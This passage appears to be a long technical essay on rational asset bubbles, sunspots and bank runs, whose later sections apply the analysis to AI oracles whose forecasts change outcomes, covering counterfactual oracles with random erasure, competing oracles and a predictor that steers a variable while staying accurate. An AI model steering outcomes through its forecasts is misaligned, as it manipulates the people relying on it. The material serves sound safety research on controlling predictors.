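Four of these eight episodes are mainly falls in price. The test can flag a crash as explosive because a series that drops at an increasing rate also gives a positive β. A rational bubble in a share price cannot be negative, so these four are not bubbles in the sense used here. Requiring an episode to last more than a year leaves only the postwar boom, the boom before Black Monday and the dot-com episode. With the same requirement, the older test leaves only the dot-com episode.

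The test can also detect bubbles that aren't there. In simulations without bubbles, Phillips and colleagues let a common statistical procedure choose how many earlier changes to include in each regression, up to 12. The test should have rejected the null hypothesis 5% of the time, but it did so 55.7% of the time with 200 observations and 79.0% with 400. They recommend fixing the number of earlier changes in advance.

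Even genuine explosive growth can have causes other than a bubble. Suppose that dividends grow by 3% a year and investors discount them at 5%, so a share costs 50 times next year's dividend. If the discount rate falls to 4.5%, 4% and then 3.5% in successive years, and investors expect each new rate to last, the price-dividend ratio rises to about 67, 100 and 200. The ratio grows faster each year, by 33%, 50% and then 100%, although the price always equals its fundamental value. Phillips and colleagues acknowledge that changing discount rates can make prices grow as they would in a bubble, and they describe their method as a warning of market exuberance, whatever its cause.

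### Freeholds and 999-year leases

*No-Bubble Condition* (Giglio, Maggiori and Stroebel, 2016) compares the prices of houses sold under two forms of ownership that should have almost the same fundamental value. In Britain and Singapore, a buyer can own a house permanently, as a freehold, or buy a lease that may last 999 years. The difference between the two prices is today's value of owning the house after the lease ends. If investors discount rents at a rate only one percentage point above rent growth, rents more than 700 years away make up less than 0.1% of the freehold's price. A larger difference between otherwise identical houses would therefore suggest a bubble.

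The price of a freehold can include a rational bubble because each buyer expects to find another buyer. In the final year of a lease, nobody would pay for a bubble because there would be no one to sell it to. Buyers in the previous year would know this, and the same reasoning extends back to the present, which rules out a rational bubble at any point in the lease. Comparing the prices of freehold and leasehold houses does not require a model of rents or discount rates, because these affect both prices in almost the same way.

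Giglio and colleagues studied 7.6 million house sales in England and Wales between 1995 and 2013. They compared houses of the same type sold in the same area in the same year, adjusting for characteristics such as size, age and condition. Their null hypothesis was that freeholds and leases with more than 700 years left have equal prices. The estimated difference was about 0.1%, and they ruled out, with 95% confidence, a bubble worth more than 1.1% of a freehold's price. House prices had risen by 86% between 2000 and 2007, and a bubble worth 0.1% of the initial price would have had to grow by 86,000% to explain that rise.

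When applied to British house prices, the test that searches every window classified 2002–2004 as a bubble. But long leases cost about 1.2% more than comparable freeholds in those years, whereas a rational bubble would make freeholds cost more. This is good evidence that explosive prices can occur without a rational bubble.

The estimates for some markets are less precise than the British average. In Singapore, the long leases cost 1.3% less than freeholds, but the margin of error allows for a bubble of about 8%. In the most expensive parts of central London, the margin allows for a bubble of about 11%. The comparison also cannot detect excessive optimism that raises the prices of leases and freeholds equally.

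Domeij and Ellingsen (2020), in *Rational Bubbles in UK Housing Markets*, question whether the leases are effectively finite. British leaseholders have a legal right to buy the freehold, and they find that this right is comprehensive and cheap to use. If so, the owner of a long lease can benefit from any bubble in the freehold, and the two could have equal prices even during a large bubble. Giglio and colleagues argue that leaseholders who buy the freehold must pay market prices and professional fees, and may have to go to court. The objection does not apply to Singapore, where leaseholders have no such right, but the estimates for Singapore are less precise.

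### Fundamentals that the economist cannot observe

In *The observable implications of self-fulfilling expectations* (1985), James Hamilton and Charles Whiteman made the more general objection that apparent evidence of a bubble can always be explained instead by people responding to fundamentals that the economist does not observe.

Suppose a drug company's existing products are worth 20 per share. It also has a new drug that must pass ten annual trials, each with a 90% chance of success, and will then pay shareholders 4.67 per share. With a discount rate of 5%, the drug is worth 1 per share before the first trial, so the share costs 21. Each success raises the drug's value by 16.7%, and a failure reduces it to zero. These are the same prices, with the same probabilities, as in the earlier example of a bubble that has a 90% chance of surviving each period. An economist who knows only prices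 and dividends cannot distinguish the two before the drug pays out. The drug has about a 65% chance of failing at some point in the ten trials, in which case the payment never appears in the data.

Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi have argued that a market can also look like a bubble when investors are unsure how fast profits will grow. With a discount rate of 5%, a share whose dividends will grow by 2.75% a year is worth about 44 times next year's dividend. If growth is equally likely to be 1% or 4.5%, average growth is still 2.75%, but the share is worth about 113 times the dividend. Shares in AI companies would be difficult to test because much of their value may depend on profits many years away, and a company that pays no dividend has no price–dividend ratio.

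Every test that needs a model of fundamentals therefore jointly tests that model and the absence of a bubble. The test of Phillips and colleagues allows for unobserved fundamentals, but only if they are no more explosive than a random walk. The drug's value violates this condition while the trials succeed. Estimates of indeterminacy in American monetary policy had the same problem, because a policy disturbance and a sunspot could produce identical inflation data.

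The tests remain useful for judging a particular explanation. If a test detects explosive prices, an economist has reason to look for a change in discount rates or expected profits that could explain them. If the test has a high detection rate for a particular kind of bubble, finding no explosive growth is evidence against that kind. McCallum's hypothesis can fail under stated assumptions about fundamentals, but prices alone cannot confirm or refute it.

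### Auditing a forecaster

An auditor cannot tell whether an influential forecaster's forecasts are arbitrary by comparing them with outcomes, because they are correct on average along every self-consistent path. If the founder's oracle announces a 90% chance of success to a hundred similar founders and ninety succeed, the companies may have had excellent prospects anyway, or the announcement may have attracted the money they needed.

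Looking for explosive behaviour would not help either, because probabilities cannot rise above 1 and an oracle that always gives a probability of 0.9 produces a stable record.

Unlike an economist studying investors, an auditor of a computer program can record everything the program receives. If the oracle gives different answers to two founders with apparently identical companies, the auditor can check whether it had relevant information about one of them. The auditor can also change an irrelevant input, such as the colour of a logo, and run the oracle again. If the forecast changes, the oracle may be using a sunspot. But a program that always chooses the highest self-consistent answer would pass this check because its forecast depends only on relevant information. An intrinsic bubble would pass for the same reason.

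The auditor could measure the oracle's influence with a comparison like the one between freeholds and leases. It would withhold forecasts from randomly chosen founders and compare their success rate with that of founders who received one. If 90% succeed with a forecast and 50% without, the forecasts raised the success rate by 40 percentage points, even if the auditor cannot observe everything that makes a company succeed. This would not show whether a forecast of 0.1 or 0.8 would also have come true. The auditor would need to know what happens after those forecasts, and the oracle's record contains no such cases if it always announces 0.9.

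## Asking whether the excluded equilibria were better

The two criteria sort self-consistent forecasts by what they depend on, not by how well people fare under them. An auditor who discovers that a forecast rests on a bubble therefore still does not know whether people would be better off without the bubble. McCallum presents his criterion as a classification scheme for positive analysis, the study of what markets do, and does not claim that it finds the outcome people should want.

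### Worthless money that helps everybody

The standard example of a beneficial bubble uses the overlapping generations model of Samuelson (1958), *An exact consumption-loan model of interest*, in which money can have value although it is intrinsically useless. Suppose everybody lives for two periods and receives 3 units of food when young and 1 when old. Food does not keep, the population is constant, and a person's utility is the logarithm of consumption when young plus the logarithm of consumption when old.

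Without money, each person eats 3 units when young and 1 when old, for a utility of ln 3 + ln 1, or about 1.10. Eating 2 in each period would give 2 × ln 2, or about 1.39. The young cannot arrange this by lending, because the people who could feed them in old age are not born yet.

The first old generation could be given some pieces of paper. If the young expect the next generation to accept the paper at the same value, they will trade 1 unit of food for it, and everybody born from then on eats 2 units when young and 2 when old. The first old generation also gains, since it eats 2 units instead of 1. The arrangement needs an endless series of generations. A generation that knew it was the last would refuse the paper, so the one before would refuse it too. Nobody pays for a bubble in a lease that will expire for the same reason.

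The paper asset pays no dividends, so its whole price is a bubble. A rule that excluded this bubble would lower every generation's utility by about 0.29 units, as much as losing 13% of its food in both periods would.

### Comparing the interest rate with growth

Tirole (1985), in *Asset Bubbles and Overlapping Generations*, worked out when such bubbles can exist in an economy that also invests in capital. A bubble has to grow at the interest rate, and the young have to buy it out of their savings. It can last if the interest rate without a bubble is below the economy's growth rate, but if that interest rate is above the growth rate, the bubble would eventually cost more than the young could pay.

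A low interest rate also means the economy invests too much. Suppose the population grows by 2% a period and capital earns 1%. If each young person gives 100 to the old instead of investing it, and later generations do the same, each person receives 102 in old age instead of 101, because there are 1.02 young people for every old one. Economists call an economy dynamically inefficient if such a change could make some generations better off without harming any other. A bubble has a similar effect, because it draws savings away from capital and raises the interest rate.

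Tirole found that when the interest rate without a bubble is positive but below the growth rate, a bubble can start at any size up to a maximum. If it starts below the maximum, it becomes negligible relative to the economy, and the resulting path is inefficient, as is the path with no bubble. Only a bubble that starts at the maximum keeps its size relative to the economy, and that path is efficient.

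The money economy has the same kinds of path, although its interest rate without a bubble is negative. Someone who eats 3 and then 1 would give up a little food when young for a third as much when old, which is an interest rate of −67%, while growth is zero. Let m be the amount of food that the whole money stock buys, per young person. The young person's best choice gives

m(t+1) = m(t) / (3 − 2m(t)).

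The value of money stays constant if m is 0 or 1. If it starts at 0.9, money gradually becomes worthless.

| Generation | Value of money when young | Consumption when young | Consumption when old | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 2.10 | 1.75 | 1.30 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 2.25 | 1.50 | 1.22 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.14 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 2.75 | 1.10 | 1.11 |

Tirole also identified two ways that bubbles can waste resources. People may use up resources to create a bubble, and they may hoard an asset that would be more useful if they consumed it. Paper money avoids most of this waste, but a bubble on gold encourages mining and keeps the metal in vaults.

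### Two meanings of "fundamental"

Money with a constant value of 1 is entirely a bubble under the asset-pricing definition but contains no bubble under McCallum's, because a constant needs no state variable. The paths in the table need yesterday's value of money as a state variable, and today's value depends on it only because people expect it to.

McCallum's criterion therefore excludes the declining paths, but it doesn't settle whether m = 0 or m = 1 is the right solution, because both are equally simple. The Blanchard–Kahn count gives a different result near each one. Near m = 1 the root is 3, so there is one stable path, while near m = 0 the root is 1/3 and there are infinitely many. Learning leads to m = 1. If people expect money to be worth 0.5 next period, it is worth 0.75 today, and if they then expect 0.75, it is worth 0.9. With further revisions, its value converges to 1.

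A tiny dividend can also change whether a price counts as a bubble. *Unique Equilibria in Models of Rational Asset* (2023) proposes adding one to remove the multiplicity of paths, which it describes as a long-standing problem. If the asset pays 0.01 units of food every period, its price can no longer fade to zero, and the only equilibrium price is about 1.005. People eat almost the same as before, about 2.0 units in each period. But the interest rate is now about 1%, and at that rate the endless dividends are worth 1.005, so the price contains no bubble.

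This result resembles one that McCallum published in 1987. Hirano and Toda (2026) recount in *Land, G versus R, and Infinite Debt Rollover* that economists have known since then that land makes an overlapping-generations economy efficient under balanced growth, because the interest rate then exceeds the growth rate. Land serves the purpose that money served in Samuelson's economy, and its price is fundamental in both senses.

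### When every equilibrium contains a bubble

The result changes if the dividend does not keep up with the economy. Suppose the paper pays 0.01 next period and the dividend halves each period after that. If the paper's price always equalled the present value of its dividends, the price would shrink with them, and people would end up eating close to 3 and 1 again. The interest rate would then approach −67%. At that rate, a unit of food next period is worth 3 units today, so each dividend's present value would be about 1.5 times that of the one before, and the total would be infinite. The price cannot both shrink and be infinite, so no bubble-free equilibrium exists.

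Hirano and Toda (2023), in *Bubble Necessity Theorem*, proved this for a broad class of models. Let G be the factor by which the economy grows in the long run, G_d the factor for dividends, and R the interest factor that would prevail if people did not trade the asset. If

R < G_d < G,

every equilibrium contains a bubble that stays large relative to the economy. In the example, the three factors are 1/3, 1/2 and 1. The paper's price starts at about 1.004, of which dividends account for only 0.02. A ban on bubbles would leave an economist with nothing to select.

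Hirano and Toda give land as a more realistic case. One sector uses only labour and the other uses labour and land. If productivity grows faster in the labour-only sector, wages rise quickly, and the young spend a fixed share of them on land whose rent rises more slowly. Suppose productivity grows by 2% a year in services and 1% in farming, a generation lasts 30 years, labour and land each receive half of farm income, and people save half their wages. In the only equilibrium, land prices rise by 2% a year while rents barely rise, and 56% of the initial land price is a bubble. Shares can also have a necessary bubble if capital grows faster than labour and firms cannot easily substitute one for the other.

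Tirole claimed in 1985 that a bubble could be necessary, but Hirano and Toda note that he gave an intuition without necessarily giving a formal proof. *Comment on 'Asset Bubbles and Overlapping Generations'* (2025) found that, apart from duplicates and papers by Hirano and Toda, only four of the 1,943 works citing Tirole discussed or used this claim. *Global Characterization of Equilibria in Tirole's (1985) Model with a Dividend-Paying Asset* (2025) has since proved that the equilibrium exists and is unique, under weaker assumptions than those of Hirano and Toda's theorem for that model.

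The theorem does not establish that actual land or share prices contain bubbles. Its conditions concern growth rates in the infinite future, which no finite record can confirm. R is also an interest rate that would apply without the asset, so nobody can observe it directly. Showing that a bubble is necessary also does not show whether the outcome is good. Hirano and Toda's paper on land finds efficient equilibria with necessary bubbles under some conditions, and *To Bubble or Not to Bubble* (2025) finds no general consensus that a bubble is equivalent to inefficiency.

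### Bubbles that ease borrowing

A bubble can also help by giving people something to borrow against. *The Macroeconomics of Rational Bubbles* (Martin and Ventura, 2018) models a small country where young people borrow from abroad to buy and create firms. If they default, courts can seize the proceeds from selling the firms but not the firms' income, so lenders will lend no more than the present value of the expected resale price. When this limit binds, the country has too little capital, and investment earns more than the world interest rate.

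Suppose that the world interest rate is 5% and capital loses 10% of its value each period. An entrepreneur with one more unit of wealth can buy one more unit of capital. She can borrow 0.9/1.05, or about 0.86, against its resale value, buy more capital with that, borrow against it again, and so on, until the extra unit of wealth supports 7 units of capital. A bubble in the price of a new firm gives the founder extra wealth of this kind, because she gets the bubble for nothing. Old bubbles do not add to investment, because the young have to pay full price for them.

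The gains last only while markets keep creating new bubbles. When they stop, credit and investment fall. Martin and Ventura describe a typical cycle, based on cases such as Spain and Ireland, in which output growth stops abruptly, foreign capital leaves, and people abandon some of the projects they started during the boom. New bubbles have no effect on investment if the borrowing limit does not bind.

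In other models, the loss of investment matters more than the easier borrowing. *Asset Bubbles and Endogenous Growth* studies an economy in which investment raises long-run productivity growth, and finds that a bubble slows growth and harms every generation born after it appears. The bubble is harmful here because it reduces capital, which is also why it helps in Tirole's inefficient economy.

An economist therefore needs to know whether the economy has too much capital or too little. One test compares what firms pay out with what they invest. Andrew Abel and colleagues found in 1989 that firms paid out at least as much as they invested, which indicates dynamic efficiency. In Tirole's model, dynamic efficiency would rule out bubbles. *Bubbly Liquidity* shows that this inference fails when capital markets are imperfect, because interest rates can be low even when investment is not excessive.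 The test can still show that a bubble is not curing overinvestment.

#### Who loses when money collapses

The money economy can be used to see who loses from a collapse. Suppose money has a 10% chance each period of becoming worthless forever. The young then hold less of it, worth about 0.89 units of food. They eat 2.11 units when young. When old, they eat 1.89 if money keeps its value and 1 if it does not.

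Their average utility is about 1.32, compared with 1.39 when money is certain to last and 1.10 without money, so before the collapse everybody prefers risky money to none. But the generation holding money when it collapses ends up with only 0.74 and would have done better if money had never existed.

### Sunspots that only add risk

The case for excluding sunspots is usually stronger than the case for excluding bubbles. Suppose two people share 4 units of food, and each person's utility is the natural log of the amount they get. If a coin toss decides who gets 3 units and who gets 1, each has an average utility of about 0.55. If they get 2 each, the total is the same but each has a utility of about 0.69. More generally, if goods are divisible and people dislike risk, giving everyone their average consumption is feasible and makes them better off than a sunspot does.

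In *Do Sunspots Matter?*, Cass and Shell (1983) asked why markets do not remove this risk. In their model, people born before the sunspot can insure against it, but people born afterwards cannot, because the insurance market closes before their birth. If everybody could take part and agreed on the probabilities, sunspots would have no effect. When some people cannot take part, sunspots can affect consumption, even in an economy that would have only one equilibrium without them.

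Cass and Shell proved that their model always has an equilibrium in which sunspots do not matter, and that this equilibrium is Pareto optimal, meaning that nobody can gain without somebody else losing. Equilibria in which sunspots matter are not Pareto optimal. Cass and Shell concluded that governments may have a role in stabilising fluctuations that have no economic cause.

The argument requires averaging over the lives a person might have had. Someone born after an unlucky sunspot might deny that the chance of being born rich after a lucky one made his treatment fair. Cass and Shell therefore defined a weaker standard that counts the same person born after different sunspots as different people. By this standard, every equilibrium in their model is optimal, even those where sunspots matter. They were inclined to doubt that a planner should weight these people by their probabilities of being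 born, and this doubt weakens their own case for intervention.

Randomness can help when goods are indivisible. If two patients each need a full dose of a medicine and only one dose exists, splitting it saves neither, while a coin toss gives each a 50% chance. Shell and Goenka (1996), in *When sunspots don't matter*, found that sunspots do not affect a finite competitive economy if people prefer mixtures to extremes, any average of two feasible allocations is also feasible, and insurance markets are perfect. Indivisible goods violate the second condition, so sunspots can matter even with full insurance. Garratt and Keister showed that the sunspot outcomes that pass their robustness test are the same as the outcomes of an economy in which people trade lottery tickets directly. A rule against sunspots could therefore remove a useful lottery when goods are indivisible.

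Excluding a sunspot can also leave people worse off, depending on which certain outcome they coordinate on instead. Money with a 10% risk of collapse is worse than money that always lasts, but better than no money. Excluding the sunspot therefore helps only if people continue to accept money.

### Two equilibria without a bubble

In a bank run, the harmful equilibrium can be as fundamental as the good one. *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 1983) models a bank whose investments pay well only if it holds them for two periods. Suppose 100 people deposit 1 unit each, and each unit invested returns 2 after two periods, or 1 if the bank ends the investment early. After one period, 25 depositors discover that they need their money immediately.

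If people invested alone, those in a hurry would get 1 and the others 2. The bank can insure them against needing their money early by paying 1.28 to anybody who withdraws early. If only the 25 people in a hurry withdraw, the remaining depositors get about 1.81 each. But if all 100 try to withdraw, the bank runs out of money after paying about 78 of them, and the rest get nothing. The average payment is then a risky 1, so everybody would have been better off without a bank.

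The relevant forecast is of the share of depositors who will withdraw early. If people expect less than 56.25%, those who can wait do better by waiting, and the actual share is 25%. If they expect more, everybody withdraws. Forecasts of 25% and 100% are therefore both self-consistent.

Neither forecast depends on a bubble, since the deposits are claims on real investments and the model ends after two periods. Neither depends on a sunspot or an extra state variable. The response function is flat at both points, so each equilibrium is isolated from the other and people can learn either one. None of the earlier checks shows which equilibrium is better, although one preserves valuable investments that the other destroys.

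A random signal may decide which equilibrium occurs. Diamond and Dybvig suggest that this signal could be a bad earnings report, a run at another bank, a negative government forecast or sunspots. They also explain that people use banks that are vulnerable to runs because, if the chance of a run is small enough, the benefits of the good equilibrium outweigh the risk.

The remedy is to change the contract so that only the good equilibrium remains. The bank could promise to stop paying early withdrawals after the first 25 people. Enough investments would then always remain to pay patient depositors more than 1.28, so they would have no reason to join a run. If the bank knows how many people will need money early, it never has to refuse any of them.

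If the number of depositors who need their money varies, the bank will sometimes have to refuse some of them. Deposit insurance avoids this because the government can tax people after it sees how many have withdrawn. Depositors who believe in the insurance do not run, although the insurance may encourage banks to take more risk. Deposit insurance differs from the central bank's threat to blow up the economy because keeping the promise would help depositors.

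### Checking welfare before excluding a forecast

To check welfare, an economist should list every self-consistent path before applying either criterion, then calculate what each person would receive on each path. The calculation has to include the people alive when the path begins, because the first old generation would gain from money, and those who hold the asset if it collapses, because they would lose.

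Lasting money is better than no money for every generation, and every depositor expects to do better without a run, so these comparisons need no further judgement. If some people gain and others lose, the economist has to state how much weight each group gets. The ranking of a random path also depends on whether people judge it by its average result or by what actually happened to them. Reporting both figures, such as 1.32 and 0.74 for risky money, makes that choice clear to the reader.

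The economist should then check which equilibria would remain after the exclusion. If every equilibrium has a bubble, excluding bubbles leaves none. If an equilibrium remains, people still need a reason to move to it. Tirole found that requiring people to hold even a tiny reserve of a useless asset leads the economy to the path with the largest sustainable bubble. Deposit insurance similarly leads depositors to the equilibrium without a run.

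A policy may also be able to provide the bubble's benefits. In the money economy, the government could take 1 unit of food from each young person and give it to an old one. Everybody would again eat 2 units when young and 2 when old, and the interest rate would rise from −67% to zero. If money had any value, that value would then have to grow until the young could no longer afford to buy it, so money could not have value. With this pension in place, the bubble-free equilibrium is unique and as good as the monetary one. Excluding the bubble without the pension would return everybody to eating 3 units when young and 1 when old.

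The founder's oracle needs the same check, since even a stable prediction can maximise the loss its designers wanted to minimise. Announcing 0.9 probably helps the founder, her investors and her customers if her product works, but announcing 0.1 would save the investors' money if it is useless. A rule that prefers the less harmful forecast therefore needs information about whether the product works.

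## Defining fundamentals when the forecast itself changes the outcome

To limit a predictor to fundamentals, we need to know which variables count as fundamental. This is fairly easy in a share market, because a company pays the same dividend whether a trader expects a price of 20 or 21. But the founder's investors decide how much money to provide after they read the oracle's answer, so the announced probability directly affects her company. If we define fundamentals as the variables that enter a model's equations in their own right, the forecast becomes one of its own fundamentals.

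Heitzig gives a formula for the founder's chance of success after the oracle announces p:

g(p) = p + (p − 0.1)(p − 0.8)(p − 0.9)(αp + β),

where α = −25/12 and β = −25/36. The self-consistent forecasts are again 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, but this curve bends further from the diagonal than the simpler formula given earlier. If the oracle gives no answer, her chance is 0.4, which is the no-report baseline.

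| Announcement | True chance of success |
|---|---|
| None | 0.40 |
| 0 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 |
| 0.4 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.42 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.95 |

Raising the announced chance by one point raises the true chance by about 0.5 points near 0.1, 1.2 points near 0.8, and 0.8 points near 0.9. Repeated corrections therefore again end at 0.1 or 0.9. Announcing 0.4 also differs from staying silent, because the announcement discourages people and lowers the true chance to 0.31.

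### Forecasting as if nobody will read the answer

One way to define a fundamentals-only forecast is as the no-report baseline, the outcome expected if nobody sees the forecast. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) designed a "counterfactual oracle" that reports this baseline. After the oracle chooses its answer, there is a small chance of an "erasure," which hides the answer from everyone. An automated system then waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy. If no erasure occurs, the operators shut the oracle down with a reward of zero and only then read the answer.

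Let E be the event that the oracle's answer is erased before anyone reads it, F the outcome and o the answer. The oracle's reward is S(F, o) if E occurs and zero otherwise. S is a proper scoring rule, such as minus the squared error, whose expected value is highest when o equals the average of F. Since the reward depends on F only when E occurs, the best answer is 𝔼(F | E), the average outcome when nobody reads the answer. The oracle cannot change that average by choosing a different answer, so a self-fulfilling forecast does not increase its expected reward.

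Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network this way to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a prediction changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the prediction. If a company would have made 6 without a published prediction, publishing a prediction of 6 changed its profit to 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. The network's error on hidden predictions fell to zero, but its error on published ones did not. This company's self-consistent forecast is 10.5, since 4.2 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. Although each company has only one self-consistent forecast, the counterfactual oracle reports a different number. Unlike McCallum's criterion, it does not select from the self-consistent forecasts.

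Heitzig objects that the forecast assumes nobody will read it, which anyone reading it knows is false. The founder was always going to read it, so it describes the wrong world. If the oracle tells her 0.4, her true chance is 0.31.

How much this objection matters depends on why someone wants the forecast. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that people who ask an oracle about future risks want predictions that prove false because somebody acts on them. An engineer who asks whether a bridge will collapse wants to know what will happen if nobody repairs it, but the founder's investors want to know what will happen to their money after they read the forecast.

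Armstrong and O'Rourke describe questions for which the best answer is the same whether or not anybody hears it. The founder's question is not one of them. If the oracle stays silent, the company has a 60% chance of failing. If the oracle announces 0.1, the chance of failure is 90%, and if it announces 0.9, the chance of success is 90%. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider the worst questions to be those in which an oracle can make an unlikely outcome likely just by predicting it.

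Even the no-report baseline may depend on more than fundamentals, because investors who receive no report still have expectations, which may rest on rumour or fashion. Merton's bank, for example, failed without any forecast from an oracle. The baseline removes the predictor's influence but leaves any bubble or sunspot that already existed.

### Allowing only structural variables

Another definition lets the report depend only on structural variables, which would affect the company even if the oracle did not exist. These include the product, the market, the founder's skill and the money in the bank. Two founders with identical companies must then receive the same forecast.

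This excludes forecasts that follow a sunspot, such as the colour of a company's logo. It also bars an oracle from announcing 0.9 merely because it did so last month. But if last month's report attracted a million dollars, that money is now a predetermined variable, like a firm's capital. The oracle may take the money into account, but may not give any further weight to the report itself.

All three self-consistent forecasts pass this test, just as a program that always chose the highest one would pass the earlier audit. The oracle could also announce 0.9 to founders with more than $100,000 in the bank and 0.1 to the rest. Cash is a structural variable, but one extra dollar barely changes a company's prospects, so the 80-point difference comes from the oracle and is arbitrary, like the size of an intrinsic bubble.

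*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that leaves a predictor even more freedom. A number z moves up or down by 1 each period. If the predictor forecasts a chance between 1/4 and 3/4 that z will move up, that forecast becomes the actual chance, so every forecast in that range is self-consistent. A predictor could announce 3/4 whenever z is below 5 and 1/4 whenever it is above 5. Its forecasts would be correct and depend only on z, a structural variable, yet they would keep z near 5.

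Bengio and colleagues exclude this kind of steering with a symmetry requirement. If the model gives no reason to distinguish up from down, the predictor must treat them alike, so a forecast of 3/4 at z = 3 requires a forecast of 1/4 at z = −3. A predictor that steers towards 5 fails because it forecasts 3/4 at both points. A predictor that steers towards zero still passes, since it forecasts 1/4 at 3 and 3/4 at −3, a gap they acknowledge. The requirement does not help in the founder's case because her response function treats success and failure differently.

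### Increasing the influence from zero

McCallum chose among solutions with the same variables by requiring the solution to remain minimal in special cases. A similar rule for the oracle is to start with the case where its report has no influence and follow the self-consistent forecast as that influence grows. This rule was devised for the founder's example and does not come from McCallum, Heitzig or other published work.

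Let s measure the report's influence, from 0 to 1, and require

p = (1 − s)·0.4 + s·g(p).

When s is 0, nobody reacts to the report and the only solution is the baseline of 0.4. When s is 1, the equation becomes p = g(p), which has all three solutions. Rearranging gives the influence at which any particular forecast is self-consistent:

s = (0.4 − p) / (0.4 − g(p)).

| Influence, s | Forecast on the path from 0.4 |
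|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 |
| 0.36 | 0.35 |
| 0.56 | 0.30 |
| 0.70 | 0.25 |
| 0.81 | 0.20 |
| 0.91 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.10 |

The path is continuous and ends at 0.1, so the rule selects 0.1. The forecasts 0.8 and 0.9 belong to a separate pair of solutions, which appears near 0.85 only when s reaches about 0.99. If the founder and her investors were slightly less responsive to the oracle, the solution near 0.1 would be the only one.

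If the baseline were 0.85, the path would rise to 0.86 at an influence of 0.69 and end at 0.9. The rule selects 0.1 for any baseline below 0.8 and 0.9 for any baseline above it. Repeatedly correcting a forecast gives the same result. Starting from 0.4, the corrections are 0.31, 0.23, 0.17, 0.14 and 0.12, approaching 0.1. This agreement gives the rule some support beyond its resemblance to McCallum's, but it depends on the response function rising. If the outcome falls steeply as the forecast rises, corrections can overshoot and never settle, even though the path remains unbroken.

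The rule also works for the moving number z. If z is equally likely to move up or down when nobody makes a forecast, the equation is p = (1 − s)·0.5 + s·p. For any s below 1, its only solution between 1/4 and 3/4 is 0.5. Following that solution to s = 1 selects 0.5 for every value of z. This rules out steering z towards 5, and also steering it towards zero, which the symmetry requirement allows.

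The forecast selected by the rule is correct, but announcing it lowers the founder's chance of success to 10%. If she had never asked the oracle, her company would have had a 40% chance.

The rule can also amplify arbitrary differences. Suppose two companies have the same product and the same response function, but one belongs to a fashionable industry, which raises its baseline to 0.85, while the other's is 0.4. The rule selects 0.9 for the first and 0.1 for the second, increasing the gap from 45 points to 80. If the fashion is a sunspot, the rule almost doubles the effect of something it was meant to exclude.

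A path can also break. From a baseline of 0.79, the forecast falls slowly to about 0.745 as s rises to 0.785. Just beyond that, this solution disappears, leaving only one at about 0.47, which leads to 0.1. Letting s fall back to about 0.765 before raising it again keeps the curve continuous and also leads to 0.1. But if the oracle's influence grew steadily, its forecast would have to drop suddenly by more than 27 points.

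A baseline of 0.81 leads to a forecast of 0.9, whereas a baseline of 0.79 leads to a forecast of 0.1. An error of 0.02 in the baseline can therefore change the selected forecast by 0.8.

### Finding out what would happen without a report

Reporting the baseline and increasing the influence from zero both require knowing the baseline, which nobody can observe once every founder consults the oracle. Randomly erasing some of the oracle's answers can provide an estimate, but slowly. To estimate a baseline near 0.8 to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, the oracle's operators would need the outcomes of about 6,100 similar companies that received no forecast. If they erase one answer in a hundred, they would need about 610,000 founders.

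The erased cases must also have measurable outcomes. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is useful only if doctors test the treatment when an erasure occurs. Similarly, if investors refuse to fund any company without a forecast, the erased cases show what happens to companies without money.

#### When silence is informative

An oracle can influence investors even when it gives no forecast. Suppose it hides 2% of its forecasts at random and withholds another 10% because its confidence in the company is low. Five out of six missing forecasts then indicate low confidence, so investors who see no forecast have reason to stay away. The success rate of companies with missing forecasts would reflect this reaction as well as the companies' quality. Hiding forecasts at random avoids this problem only if investors can tell which ones were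 hidden at random and which were withheld.

Bengio and colleagues use the no-forecast case as the reference point for a different purpose. Their proposed system withholds a forecast if releasing it would raise the probability of harm too much compared with giving none. They note that this assumes withholding is the cautious choice, and that cases where withholding carries its own risks need a separate analysis. One such case is a warning system that issues no alert before a flood.

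#### When people ask again

People still want an answer after it is erased, so Rubi and Johannes expect operators to repeat or rephrase an important question until they get a reply. The oracle would then learn from a world that its answers on that subject influenced.

Asking a second oracle causes the same problem. Suppose half of the founders whose answers are erased consult another trusted oracle, which always announces 0.9. Those founders succeed 90% of the time and the others 40%, so the first oracle learns a baseline of 0.65. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore forbid operators to ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure. The first oracle should estimate the outcome when nobody reads either oracle's answer.

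That rule is hard to enforce when different companies own the oracles. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) notes that building one oracle would be evidence that others could exist. Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each ask their own counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle ignores its own influence but accounts for the other's.

In the founder's example, if oracle B announces b and oracle A assumes that people will see only B's answer, A's best forecast is g(b). B responds to A in the same way. Starting from 0.4, they move through 0.31 and 0.23 towards 0.1. They can both keep their forecasts unchanged only if they agree on 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9, which are the self-consistent forecasts, even though neither oracle was trying to find one.

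Rubi and Johannes consider asking an oracle to imagine a world in which no oracles exist or can exist. They find this safer but less useful. Predictions about a world without AI could still include good safety research, but not good policies for delaying advanced AI. There is also no clear line between an oracle and the many systems and people that already make forecasts. Nor can anyone train an oracle on outcomes from a world without oracles.

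They also suggest imagining that a simpler oracle, which gives fixed probabilities, has replaced the real one. If the simple oracle always announces 0.5, the real one should predict g(0.5), or about 0.42. This gives a single answer without a search for self-consistent forecasts. But the founder's chance would fall to about a third once she read that forecast. Whoever chooses the simple oracle also affects the forecast, since one that always announced 0.9 would lead to an answer of 0.9.

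#### When past reports become data

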